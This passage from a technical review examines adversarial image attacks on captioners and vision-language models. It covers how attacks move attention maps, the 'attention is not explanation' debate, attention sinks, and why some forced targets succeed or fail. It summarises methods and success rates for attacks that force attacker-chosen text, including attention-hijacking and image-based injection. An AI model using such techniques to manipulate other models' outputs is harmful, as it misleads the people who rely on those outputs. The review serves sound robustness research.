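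The same problem affects a second observation. The heads still favoured the image when the attack also worked with a new question, but this pattern broke down when the attack failed. Wang and colleagues infer that the attack transfers to new questions when the attention pattern persists. But the model wrote the target response in the successful cases and a normal answer in the failed ones, so the difference in attention may partly reflect the different words. Feeding the target response to the decoder in both cases would remove the difference in wording.

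They then made the shift part of the attack by adding a penalty for each selected head whenever its average attention to an image token was less than a set multiple of its average attention to a text token. The table compares this attack with an ordinary gradient attack by the share of attempts that produced the target response.

| Model | Same question, ordinary | Same question, with attention penalty | Unrelated questions, ordinary | Unrelated questions, with attention penalty |
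|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.0% | 23.8% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 97.8% | 3.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 88.0% | 1.6% | 66.2% |

On InternVL-2.5, the ordinary attack could already force the response to the original question without directly targeting attention. The penalty helped most with other questions, which is plausible because a response that depends less on the text should survive a change of question. Wang and colleagues also changed how the step size decreases during the attack, so attention may not explain the whole gain.

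### Can the words change while the model looks at the same place?

Xu and colleagues' attack on DenseCap changed the captions but largely kept the regions. DenseCap proposes 1,000 rectangular regions in an image, ranks them by confidence and writes a separate caption for each. The attacker pairs every original region with the same target caption and treats these pairs as the correct output. The loss is DenseCap's own training loss plus a penalty for distortion. Four of the five terms in the training loss concern the regions, and one concerns the words.

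The model often found the same objects as before but described them wrongly. In one photograph, it drew boxes around the plates and labelled them "a window on a building". In another, the top box enclosed a tree on the left for four different target captions, but its caption matched or resembled the target each time, for example "head of a person" or "the water is calm".

Xu and colleagues tried each of five target captions on 1,000 images. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five top-ranked captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. Of the 5,000 attempts, 17 failed, and the paper reports a success rate of 99.65%. With 1,000 target captions and five images, the rate was 97.24%.

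A score of 0.15 is a loose match, and only one caption in five had to reach it. When the target was "this is an outside scene", the top captions for one image included "a scene outside", but also "a train is on the tracks". Exact matches were less common. For three of the five target captions, the top-ranked caption was identical to the target in at least half of the images.

The captions can therefore change almost completely while the boxes stay similar, much as in the first attack on the three-region example. However, a box selects an area to describe, whereas an attention map divides a fixed amount of weight among all areas. Because the loss favored keeping the original regions, the result does not show that the region finder is robust to the attack. Xu and colleagues judged the similarity by looking at examples.

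A more recent example changes an attribute instead of an object. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes an attack on the component that passes image information to the language model. This component produces several output vectors, each with its own attention map. In a photograph of a boy in a snowsuit, the attacker wanted to change the colour of a house from "brown" to "red". The highest similarity between any output vector and "red" rose from 0.179 to 0.363. In the attacked image, the map for that vector highlighted the house, while the map for "snowsuit" stayed on the boy's clothing.

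Here there was little need for attention to move away from the house, because that is the region the model should use to determine the house's colour. Replacing "woman" with "dog" may require a shift if another part of the picture looks more like a dog. Attribute changes may therefore cause smaller shifts than noun changes, but one photograph isn't enough to establish that. The comparison also selects the output vector most similar to "red" separately for the clean and attacked images, so the two maps may belong to different vectors.

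### How far does attention move in current models?

Most recent studies answer this question with pictures instead of numbers. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* is an exception. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attacking the most-attended tenth of the image lowered the mean attention weight per patch there from 0.0068 to 0.0035, and attention to the other regions rose.

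The size of a shift is hard to interpret without a comparison, since any disturbance might move the map somewhat. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) makes this comparison for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In clean images, the tokens attended to the robot arm and other relevant objects. Covering part of the image with a patch of random noise left the maps largely stable, but an adversarial patch drew much of the attention to itself and away from these objects. The effect appeared in both the first and last layers, with attention averaged over all heads in each.

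The first-layer result gives some evidence about the mechanism because, in a language model of the usual design, a text token's query in that layer comes from the token itself, before any image information has reached it. If the text is unchanged, only changes in the image tokens' keys can move the first-layer map. In later layers, the attack may have altered the queries too. The study didn't try to force a word, but its random patch is the kind of control that the "dog" figures lack.

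The direction of the shift varies by attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) presents an attack that disrupts the matching of images and texts, and its example maps spread towards the background. The paper treats this spread as a sign of success. In *Hidden Tail* (2025), an attack that makes Qwen2.5-VL use extra computing resources produced a more intense and more diffuse map. That map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each area affects an output, so it can change even if the attention weights do not.

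An attacker can concentrate attention on a patch, spread it over the background, shift it from text to image, or leave it where it was. The derivation allows all of these outcomes because the softmax fixes only the sum of the weights, and the attack's loss determines which changes are useful.

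## Does the moved map show what made the model write the new word?

Suppose an attack changes "a woman is holding a donut" to "a dog is holding a donut", and the brightest patch of the noun's attention map moves from the woman's face to a brown cushion. This move may not show that the captioner wrote "dog" because it misidentified the cushion as a dog. Xu and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion about their question-answering models, writing that the shift of attention from the stop sign to the street sign "leads to predicting a one-way traffic sign".

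The moved map shows what made the model write the new word only if a region's attention weight reflects its influence on the word and the map comes from a layer that affects the word. The change in weights must also have caused the change of word, but it could instead be a side effect of the new image features.

Even in a simple captioner, a region with a high attention weight can have less influence on the word than a region with a low one, because a region's contribution also depends on its features. If the cushion has a weight of 0.6 and "dog" evidence of 0.1, it adds 0.06 to the total for "dog". A shoe with a weight of 0.1 and evidence of 4 adds 0.40, although it looks dark on the map.

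### Different weights, same prediction

Researchers on language models have argued about this since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models similar to a captioner with soft attention, except that the attention weights apply to words in a text instead of regions of an image. Most tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital record carries the code for diabetes. Others involved comparing two sentences or answering questions about a text.

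Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With an encoder that reads the text in both directions, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the two-way encoder mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so a weight on the vector for "waste" is also a weight on other words. They concede that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance.

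They then changed the weights by hand and kept the encoder's vectors as they were. When they shuffled the weights for one negative film review 100 times, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without moving the prediction by more than 0.01. In the same review, the largest weight moved from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. They found such weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was records of patients with diabetes, where moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telling words carry most of the evidence.

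Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so it might never produce the weights that were inserted by hand. The search also had a lot of freedom, because it ran separately for each text and an average film review has 179 words whose contributions only have to add up to one number. Finding another set of weights that works does not show that the original set was irrelevant.

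Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on six of the two-answer tasks. They compared models that gave every word equal attention weight with models that learned the weights, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On one set of news articles, F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped that dataset because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. The gap was larger for diabetes, where F1 was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones.

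Aneja and colleagues' convolutional captioner scored nearly as well on CIDEr without attention, which raises the same doubt. However, that score is an average over whole captions, so a few nouns could still depend heavily on attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the ordinary model eight times from different random starting values to measure how much its attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives look less remarkable. Next, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, although the new weights differed less from the originals than the hand-inserted ones did. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes words one at a time. The table shows its F1 scores.

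| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with the weights it learned for itself, so the original weights must carry information about which words matter. It performed much worse with the alternative weights, except for anaemia.

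The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both found that different attention weights can give nearly the same predictions. They differ over what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept attention as a plausible account of a prediction, but their results lead them to caution anyone who wants the one faithful account. The claim about the cushion requires a faithful account, because it is about what caused the word. Their defence of attention therefore does little to support it.

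Neither paper tested captioning, and Jain and Wallace explicitly excluded tasks that generate sentences. Their finding that almost any attention weights give the same prediction may not apply to the nouns in a caption. A captioner chooses among thousands of words, so changing the weights can alter the result in many more ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had more effect on questions about news articles, the most open-ended of the tasks. The mixing problem probably does apply to captioning, because each cell of the captioner's grid depends on pixels outside its own square. In current models, the image tokens have also usually exchanged information in the encoder before the language model receives them.

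Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model, using only tasks where attention weights agree with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even in these tasks. However, whether people trust a model is separate from whether a map shows what caused its output, and people may distrust a correct map.

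### Does attention fall on the object a captioner names?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, measured how well the maps of *Show, Attend and Tell* match the objects in a picture. They used Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the things that the captions mention. The attention correctness of a word is the sum of the attention weights inside its box:

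$$AC(y_t) = \sum_{i \in R_t} a_{ti}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the box for word $y_t$, and $a_{ti}$ is the weight of location $i$ when the captioner predicts that word. If four cells lie in the box and have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, the correctness is their sum, 0.54. A phrase such as "a black dog" gets the highest score among its words. This slightly favours the captioner over a map with equal weights, which scores the same for every word. Liu and colleagues report that averaging the words' scores instead did not change their main conclusion.

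They ran two tests on 1,000 photographs. In one, they used teacher forcing to make the captioner follow the human captions, which gave 14,566 noun phrases. In the other, the captioner generated its own captions, and they kept the 909 phrases that also appeared word for word in a human caption of the same photograph.

| Captions | Objects | Correctness with equal weights | Correctness of the captioner |
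|---|---|---|---|
| Human | All | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Generated | All | 0.400 | 0.520 |
| Generated | Small | 0.120 | 0.248 |
| Generated | Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 |
| Generated | Large | 0.736 | 0.812 |

The captioner attends to the named object more than chance would predict, but not by much. For small objects, it puts twice the attention weight expected by chance inside the object's bounding box, but three quarters of the weight still falls outside. Maps therefore often miss the named object even without an attack, so a cushion highlighted in the map of an attacked photograph is weaker evidence than it seems of what made the model write the new word.

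The lower score on human captions may partly come from teacher forcing. If the captioner would have written "table" where the human caption has "clock", the test still compares its attention with the box for the clock. The generated phrases avoid this problem, but they include only objects that the captioner named correctly.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version with an extra loss that pulls the attention weights into the annotated boxes. Correctness on generated captions rose from 0.520 to 0.579, and BLEU-4 rose from 20.1 to 21.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100). This suggests that better-placed attention helps a little, although the boxes also gave the model information that the ordinary version lacked. They also report that captions with high correctness scored better than those with low correctness (28.1 against 25.4). However, a photograph of one large dog is easy both to describe and to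 attend to, so this correlation could arise even if attention didn't influence the words.

All these numbers measure agreement with annotators, and a captioner could score well even if its decoder didn't use the weights. Under attack, the photograph also contains no dog to draw a box around. A researcher could still measure how much weight leaves the woman's box, which might help detect the attack but wouldn't show how the shift affected the word.

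### Heads that find objects, and bright tokens with little content

Drawing an attention map also requires choosing which weights to show. The "dog" figures in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, for example, might show any of the convolutional captioner's three layers. If the map moved in the first layer but the prediction of "dog" depended mostly on the third, a figure of the first layer would show a shift that had little effect on the word.

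Current models have many more attention heads to choose from. Kang and colleagues found a few heads in each model that reliably mark the named object. They selected heads by two properties of their attention weights. A large enough share of a head's attention had to fall on the image (at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and its high-attention cells had to form few, compact clusters. They then counted how often each head ranked among the ten most compact over 1,000 pairs of images and phrases. In every model they tested, the maps from the heads chosen most often also tended to overlap most with the object's true outline.

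These heads would suit an attack figure better than an average over all heads. But they are selected only by where their weights fall, so a head can qualify without affecting the answer. Kang and colleagues also took their maps from the last token of the input text, which is often a full stop. The maps therefore show the object that the user named, before the model has written anything. To study a forced "dog", a researcher would need the map from the position where the model predicts that word.

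Some image tokens are bright in the attention map whatever the word. *See What You Are Told* (2025) calls them visual attention sinks. In its example, image tokens unrelated to "banana" get high weights for the text token "banana" and also for other words. Similarly, language models are known to put much of their attention on tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that opens a text. *VASparse* (2025) reports that most sinks in vision-language models are text tokens of this kind, including full stops.

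The two findings are compatible, because an attention map of the image leaves out attention to the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured both in ten models from four families. In the seven models whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, one text token received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question. A few image tokens could still receive most of the attention that went to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens received 66% of it in the layer where their share was highest, and in Pixtral-12B a single token received 76%. Each of these tokens lay outside the object in question and received at least a hundred times what an even split would have given it.

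The language model seems to create these sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks took 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also finds that the language model's sinks differ from the image encoder's. The language model's sinks are nearly identical across images even before the first layer (with a similarity above 0.95), so they can hardly encode what is in a particular photograph.

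Zhang and colleagues then removed the visual sinks to see what depended on them. A visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. They shifted the key's component along that direction to the median of all image tokens and left queries and values unchanged. The table shows the effect on questions about small details in photographs.

| Model | Image attention on the brightest token | Brightest token lies on the object | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
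|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, the edit changed the map dramatically but hardly changed the answers. The freed attention went back to the text sink, so the object often became the brightest part of the picture without gaining any attention weight. When Zhang and colleagues instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still did not improve. In Gemma-4-12B, the edit barely changed the map but changed 15% of the answers. Most of that model's layers attend only within a limited window and can't reach the text sink. The image tokens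 that act as sinks instead carry ordinary values, which shows that bright tokens are not always empty.

An attack could therefore move the map of a current model for reasons that have little to do with the new word. A perturbation that weakened the sinks would make some other region the brightest, as the edit did, and one that turned a patch's key towards the text sink would make that patch bright. When Zhang and colleagues gave this key to eight random image tokens, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the image attention, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length.

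The convolutional captioner is probably less prone to such effects, because it uses the same vector for a region's score and its content. A region whose vector is all zeros scores 0, so it can be the brightest only if all the others score below 0.

### Swapping the weights and the features

Combining the attention weights from one image with the features from the other directly tests whether the moved weights caused the word. In this invented example, the attack changes the weights on the woman's face and the cushion from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7. With clean features, the lead of "dog" over "woman" is −3 for the face and 1 for the cushion. The attack raises these leads to −1 and 3. The table shows the weighted total for each combination, assuming nothing else affects the choice between the two words.

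| Weights | Features | Lead of "dog" over "woman" | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | −2.2 | woman |
| Clean | Attacked | −0.2 | woman |
| Attacked | Clean | −0.2 | woman |
| Attacked | Attacked | 1.8 | dog |

The attack needed to change both the attention weights and the features to produce "dog". Restoring only the clean weights brings back "woman", so the moved map was necessary. Restoring only the clean features also brings back "woman", so the moved map was not enough by itself.

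In the convolutional captioner, the researcher would have to hold the attention weights fixed in all three layers. Restoring one layer at a time would then show which map matters. The researcher would also have to swap the whole-image vector separately. If the attacked vector produces "dog" even with clean weights and a clean grid, attention played no part. The words before the noun should be the same in every run.

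Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since clean weights and attacked features may never occur together in practice. Almost any disturbance could also undo an attack that stops soon after reaching its target. A sensible control would be to add a little random noise to a copy of the attacked photograph and insert the weights from that copy instead. If "dog" also disappears in the control, its disappearance under the clean weights is only weak evidence that the word depended on the moved attention.

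Once the researcher has the attention map, a simpler test needs no further access to the weights. The researcher restores the original pixels on the cushion, leaves the rest of the attacked photograph alone and runs the captioner again. If it still writes "dog", the altered pixels on the cushion were not needed. If it returns to "woman", they were needed, but the test doesn't show whether they acted through the cushion's attention weight or its content. Restoring an equally large area elsewhere would show whether the effect is specific to the cushion. The reverse test keeps the perturbation on the cushion and removes it everywhere else.

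Xu and colleagues and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* show maps before and after an attack, but report none of these tests. Attacks that target attention directly, such as *VIP* and *Attention Hijacking*, come closer, but they change the attention weights by changing the pixels, which also changes the features. Zhang and colleagues' edit separates keys from values, but they applied it to unattacked images. A researcher could apply the same procedure to an attacked image by replacing each token's key with its key from the clean image, keeping the attacked values, and checking whether the model still writes "dog".

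## What makes some captioners and some words harder to attack?

In 2019, Xu and colleagues, the group behind the partial-caption attacks, attacked three captioners directly and found large differences in robustness. The captioner without attention was the hardest to attack. Chen and colleagues had concluded that neither attention nor the choice of encoder and decoder significantly affects robustness, but they based this on computing perturbations for *Show and Tell* and trying the altered photographs on *Show, Attend and Tell*.

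### Transfer between two captioners

Both captioners in Chen and colleagues' test used Inception-v3 as the encoder, but training had adjusted its weights differently in each. The test included only perturbations that had made *Show and Tell* write the exact target sentence. In one example, the target for a photograph of a bathroom was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and *Show, Attend and Tell* wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air".

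Two captioners often describe the same picture in different words, so Chen and colleagues measured how much the new caption overlapped with the target instead of requiring an exact match. They compared this overlap with the BLEU-1 score of 0.649 between the two models' captions of unaltered photographs. The table shows four of their nine settings, with distortion on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Constant $c$ | Margin $\epsilon$ | Mean L2 distortion | BLEU-1 against the target | BLEU-1 against the original caption |
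|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.27 | 0.395 | 0.474 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.47 | 0.484 | 0.347 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10.95 | 0.527 | 0.337 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.78 | 0.534 | 0.339 |

In the first row, the new captions were still closer to the original captions than to the targets. The best result, 0.534, required about ten times the distortion that Show-and-Fool needed on Show and Tell itself.

Chen and colleagues note that 0.534 is close to 0.649 and call the perturbations highly transferable. But BLEU-1 is never near zero for such captions, because nearly all of them contain "a" and "on". The new captions in the last row presumably had little to do with the original photographs, yet they still scored 0.339 against the original captions. The best transfer score, 0.534, is about 63% of the way from 0.339 to 0.649. BLEU-4 gives the same share, since its score of 0.245 is also about 63% of the way from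 0.066 to 0.352.

Xu and colleagues later counted a transfer as successful only if the second captioner wrote the exact target sentence. Only 0.03% of their perturbations for *Show and Tell* succeeded on *Show, Attend and Tell*, and the highest rate between any two of their captioners was 2.34%. These results are compatible with the earlier study, because a perturbation can make another captioner describe the target sentence's subject without reproducing its wording.

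Neither result shows how hard each captioner is to attack directly. A perturbation can transfer between two captioners because their encoders are similar, even if one would need far more distortion than the other when attacked directly.

The transferred images also shifted the attention of *Show, Attend and Tell*. Chen and colleagues show attention maps for three photographs and describe them as significantly misaligned after the attack. They computed the perturbations on a captioner without attention, so the shift was a side effect, at least in these examples.

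### Direct attacks on three captioners

Xu and colleagues' third captioner was SCST (self-critical sequence training), which uses attention and is trained partly by reinforcement learning. The table shows their results with expectation maximisation and $\lambda$ = 0.1. Distortions are for complete captions, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Captioner | Encoder | Complete caption | Mean L2 distortion | One fixed word |
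|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Show, Attend and Tell* | ResNet-101 | 99.26% | 4.28 | 89.08% |
| SCST | ResNet-101 | 99.20% | 5.20 | 63.44% |
| Show and Tell | Inception-v3 | 44.04% | 4.60 | 46.06% |
| Show and Tell | ResNet-101 | 34.28% | 4.97 | 38.18% |

The main comparison used different encoders, which could have explained the gap. In the supplement, *Show and Tell* has the same type of encoder as the other two captioners, and the gap between it and *Show, Attend and Tell* widens from 55 to 65 percentage points for complete captions.

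Xu and colleagues explain the gap by when the image enters the decoder: only once in Show and Tell, but at every step in the other two. Write $v$ for the image vector, $h_t$ for the decoder's memory at word $t$, and $z_t$ for the logits. In Show and Tell, the effect of the image on word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial h_0}\,\frac{\partial h_0}{\partial v}.$$

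Each further word multiplies the gradient by another factor. If each memory step shrinks the gradient by 30%, 49% of it remains at the second word and only 4% at the ninth. In the other two captioners, the image also feeds directly into word $t$, so the gradient has a short path as well as the long one through memory.

Adam rescales its steps, so a small gradient alone would not make the attack fail. But the early words would dominate the total gradient, and altering the late words would take larger pixel changes, which the distortion penalty discourages.

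On this account, later words should be harder to force. Xu and colleagues tested the first seven word positions in Show and Tell and found that attacks succeeded less often at later positions, both for complete captions and for single fixed words.

But other causes would produce the same decline. In a complete caption, errors carry over to later words. If each word had a 95% chance of being right when all the words before it were right, the first seven would all be right only about 70% of the time. When only one word is fixed, a later position has more free words before it, which adds uncertainty. The same measurement on *Show, Attend and Tell* would help separate these causes from the weak gradient, but Xu and colleagues report positions only for Show and Tell.

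### Does the decoder forget the image?

Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, provide a more direct test, although they did not attack anything. They compared four simple captioners without attention, which differ in where the image vector enters:

- as the starting memory of the decoder;
- as the decoder's first input, before any word, as in Show and Tell;
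- together with every word;
- after the recurrent network, just before the softmax, in a design called merge.

The recurrent network in the merge design processes only words, so it has no image information to lose. Researchers computed the gradient of each generated word's probability with respect to the image vector.

In nine-word captions, the gradient peaked at the second and ninth words, which were mostly nouns. The peak at the ninth word was lower in all four designs. Forgetting the image cannot be the whole reason, because the merge design's recurrent network never receives the image. As the caption grows, the words already written increasingly determine the next one, so the image matters less.

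The decline was much steeper when the image served as the starting memory, which suggests some forgetting. But the design that resembles Show and Tell did not show this steep decline. The captioner that received the image with every word had a low gradient throughout, whereas Xu and colleagues' account implies a high one for the late words. Tanti and colleagues suspect that this captioner stores little of the image because it receives the image again with each word.

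They also replaced each image with a very different one and kept the words the same. In the three designs that mix image and words in the decoder's memory, the swap changed the memory less as the caption grew, which again suggests forgetting. But the final word probabilities changed by similar amounts in all four designs.

These gradients are an imperfect guide to attacks. The gradient of a word's probability is small whenever that probability is close to 1, so a low value for "of" may only mean that "of" was very likely. The gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to the image vector of an ordinary photograph, and an attack changes that vector much more.

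Still, the peaks suggest that nouns are easier to change through the image than prepositions are. The later thesis *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) gives two likely reasons for the peaks: captions mostly name concrete objects, and the encoder learned its features by recognising objects. The output was also about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image, so changing the previous word may be an easier way to force an unusual preposition.

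### Is attention a weakness?

Unlike *Show and Tell*, *Show, Attend and Tell* uses attention weights, represents the image as a grid of region vectors, and receives image information before every word. Xu and colleagues' experiment changes all three at once, so it does not show that attention makes a captioner easier to attack. Testing a captioner that receives the unweighted average of the grid before every word would show whether the weights themselves matter.

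Feeding the image at every step also doesn't explain why attacks with a single fixed word succeeded in 89.08% of attempts on *Show, Attend and Tell* but only 63.44% on SCST. Reinforcement learning may have concentrated SCST's probabilities on fewer phrasings, but nobody tested this. As with partial captions on *Show, Attend and Tell*, the search probably limits the success rate.

The low rates for *Show and Tell* also depend on the trained copy and the attack's settings, since Chen and colleagues reached 95.8% on the same captioner. Their successful attacks had a mean distortion of 1.11, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, while Xu and colleagues needed 1.69 to reach 94.02% on *Show, Attend and Tell*. By that comparison, *Show and Tell*, which has no attention, is no harder to attack.

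The comparison is rough, because the targets and encoders differed and Xu and colleagues included failed attempts in their average. But it casts doubt on whether Show and Tell is inherently harder to attack. A fairer test would plot success against distortion for both captioners, with the same encoder and a separate search for each image.

### Answers that do not fit the question

The wording of the target had a clearer effect, seen first in visual question answering. Xu and colleagues, who attacked MCB and N2NMN, took 6,000 questions with their human answers and tried to make the models give each answer for five photographs. Success rates ranged from 94.25% to 96.15% across the models and photographs, so the choice of photograph hardly mattered.

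They then tested the attack with ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 photographs. In both models, it worked on every photograph for nine of the pairs and on none for the tenth, but the resistant pair differed between the models. The attack never made MCB answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and it never made N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?"

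In a third test, each target answer was the wrong type for its question, such as a number for a question about colour. Success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly worse, at 6.8% and 3.8%.

A simplified model shows how the language prior could produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Suppose an answer's logit is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the image. For "What colour is the bus?", the question part is 6 for "red", 5 for "blue" and −4 for "two". Within the permitted distortion, the attacker can set the image part of any answer anywhere from −4 to 4. "Blue" can then beat "red" by 9 to 2, but "two" can reach only 0, which is still below "red", because changing the image doesn't change the question part.

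Real models combine image and question in more complicated ways, but one failed attack on MCB is consistent with this explanation. The question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". The attack removed any sensible answer but did not produce the target. MCB's most probable answers afterwards were "yes", "middle" and "on wall", each with a probability of about 4%.

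The prior follows the training data, so it can work against an answer that a human reader would find reasonable, such as "playing wii". Xu and colleagues found that the question-answer pairs that resisted attack tended to be rare in the training set. N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers than MCB, often regardless of the image, which may be why attacks on it reached lower probabilities.

### Sentences a captioner seldom writes

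In a captioner, the words already written act as the question. Nearly all the experiments on captioners used targets that a captioner had written for another photograph, so the language prior supported them. Xu and colleagues (2019) also ran a small test with other sentence styles. Only *Show, Attend and Tell* produced a passive target, while SCST and *Show and Tell* kept to the active voice. None of the three produced a target with a relative clause.

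They conclude that captioners are less flexible than people. This may be true, but they show only one example of each style and report no success rates. Chen and colleagues' copy of Show and Tell described an unaltered photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table", which contains a relative clause. It also generated "A bus is parked on the side of the street", which has the form of a passive. The difficulty may therefore lie in the particular sentences rather than in their grammatical constructions.

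Untargeted attacks seem at first to contradict the idea that captioners have a strong language prior. Xu and colleagues lowered the probability of the original caption without specifying a new one. *Show, Attend and Tell* produced ungrammatical text in both of their examples, and they infer that captioners have not learned grammar very well.

The loss is another possible explanation. The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so an attack can lower it without limit by making a single word extremely improbable. If the attack suppresses the opening "a", the captioner must start with a word it rarely writes first, and it has had little training in continuing from such a word. The loss does not favour a fluent replacement, and the language prior, though strong after familiar openings, does not rule out bad sentences.

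### Fluent and false captions

The language prior can stop an attacker from making a captioner write "partly" after "a man riding a", but not "horse" when the photograph shows a bicycle, because "a man riding a horse" is an ordinary caption. Almost every caption in the training set is false for any one photograph, and the attacker can choose among them.

The changes that matter most to a reader are often the ones the prior does least to prevent. "Man" and "woman" fit nearly the same sentences, as do "red" and "green". *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows a small perturbation making a current model describe a military tank as an ambulance, another vehicle that a caption could plausibly mention.

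An attacker can also rephrase a target that the captioner won't produce, for example by making the same false claim in an active sentence instead of a passive one. When a target specifies only some of the words, the captioner's language prior even helps the attacker by filling in the rest with fluent text, which makes the caption less likely to arouse suspicion.

### Does the limit still hold in 2025 and 2026?

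Current vision-language models seem much less restricted. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL with ten images, ten target outputs and five prompts. About 90% of the attempts succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o. One target was the full name of a machine learning conference, which the models wrote in reply to "Please describe the image."

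That reply is no better a match for the request than "two" is for a question about colour. The new attack changed no pixel value by more than 16 steps out of 255, while the old one allowed a root-mean-square change of 20, so larger perturbations do not explain the difference from the older question-answering models.

The same study used random sequences of tokens as targets to stop models from describing 874 paintings by Van Gogh. With a limit of 4 steps per pixel value, the attack protected between 78.29% and 90.35% of the paintings, depending on the model. The aim was a nonsensical description, so the models did not necessarily produce the exact target sequence for the protected paintings.

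*Attention Hijacking* reports a stricter test, in which Wang and colleagues (a different group) tried to make InternVL-2.5 output randomly generated, unordered words. With the original question, success stayed above 90% for targets of up to 60 words. If words failed independently, each word in a 60-word target would have to be correct more than 99.8% of the time to reach that rate. Success fell for longer targets, especially when the user asked an unrelated question. The lack of grammar may not be the cause, because the 2025 study also found longer targets harder in general.

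Training is one likely reason for the difference. The older captioners learned only from captions, and MCB chose from a fixed list of answers. A large language model also has to copy names, continue lists and repeat odd strings on request, so it must be able to give a high probability to almost any sequence in the right context. Its image tokens are part of that context, so an altered image might act somewhat like an instruction to write the target, although these experiments do not show that it does.

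The choice of target has some effect. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested target texts that differed in length and frequency of use. The attack worked well overall, but the similarity between output and target varied with the text.

*VisInject* (2026) grades separately whether an attack disrupted the answer and whether the chosen phrase appeared. It counts a phrase of the same kind, such as "account number" in place of "card number", as a partial success, which offers a way to study near misses. If models often made such substitutions for rare targets but seldom for common ones, the language prior would still be influencing the result.

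## Can attention maps tell an attacker which pixels to change?

In most of the attacks described so far, the optimiser selects which pixels to change from the whole image. Some later attacks use an attention map to choose the regions beforehand, on the assumption that changing a pixel in a region with a large attention weight alters the caption more than the same change elsewhere.

The formula for small changes to the attended vector supports this, because it multiplies both the change in a region's features and the change in its score by the region's weight $a_i$. If noise adds 1 unit of "dog" evidence to a region, the total for "dog" rises by 0.50 when the region's weight is 0.50, but by only 0.05 when the weight is 0.05.

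### When the map misleads

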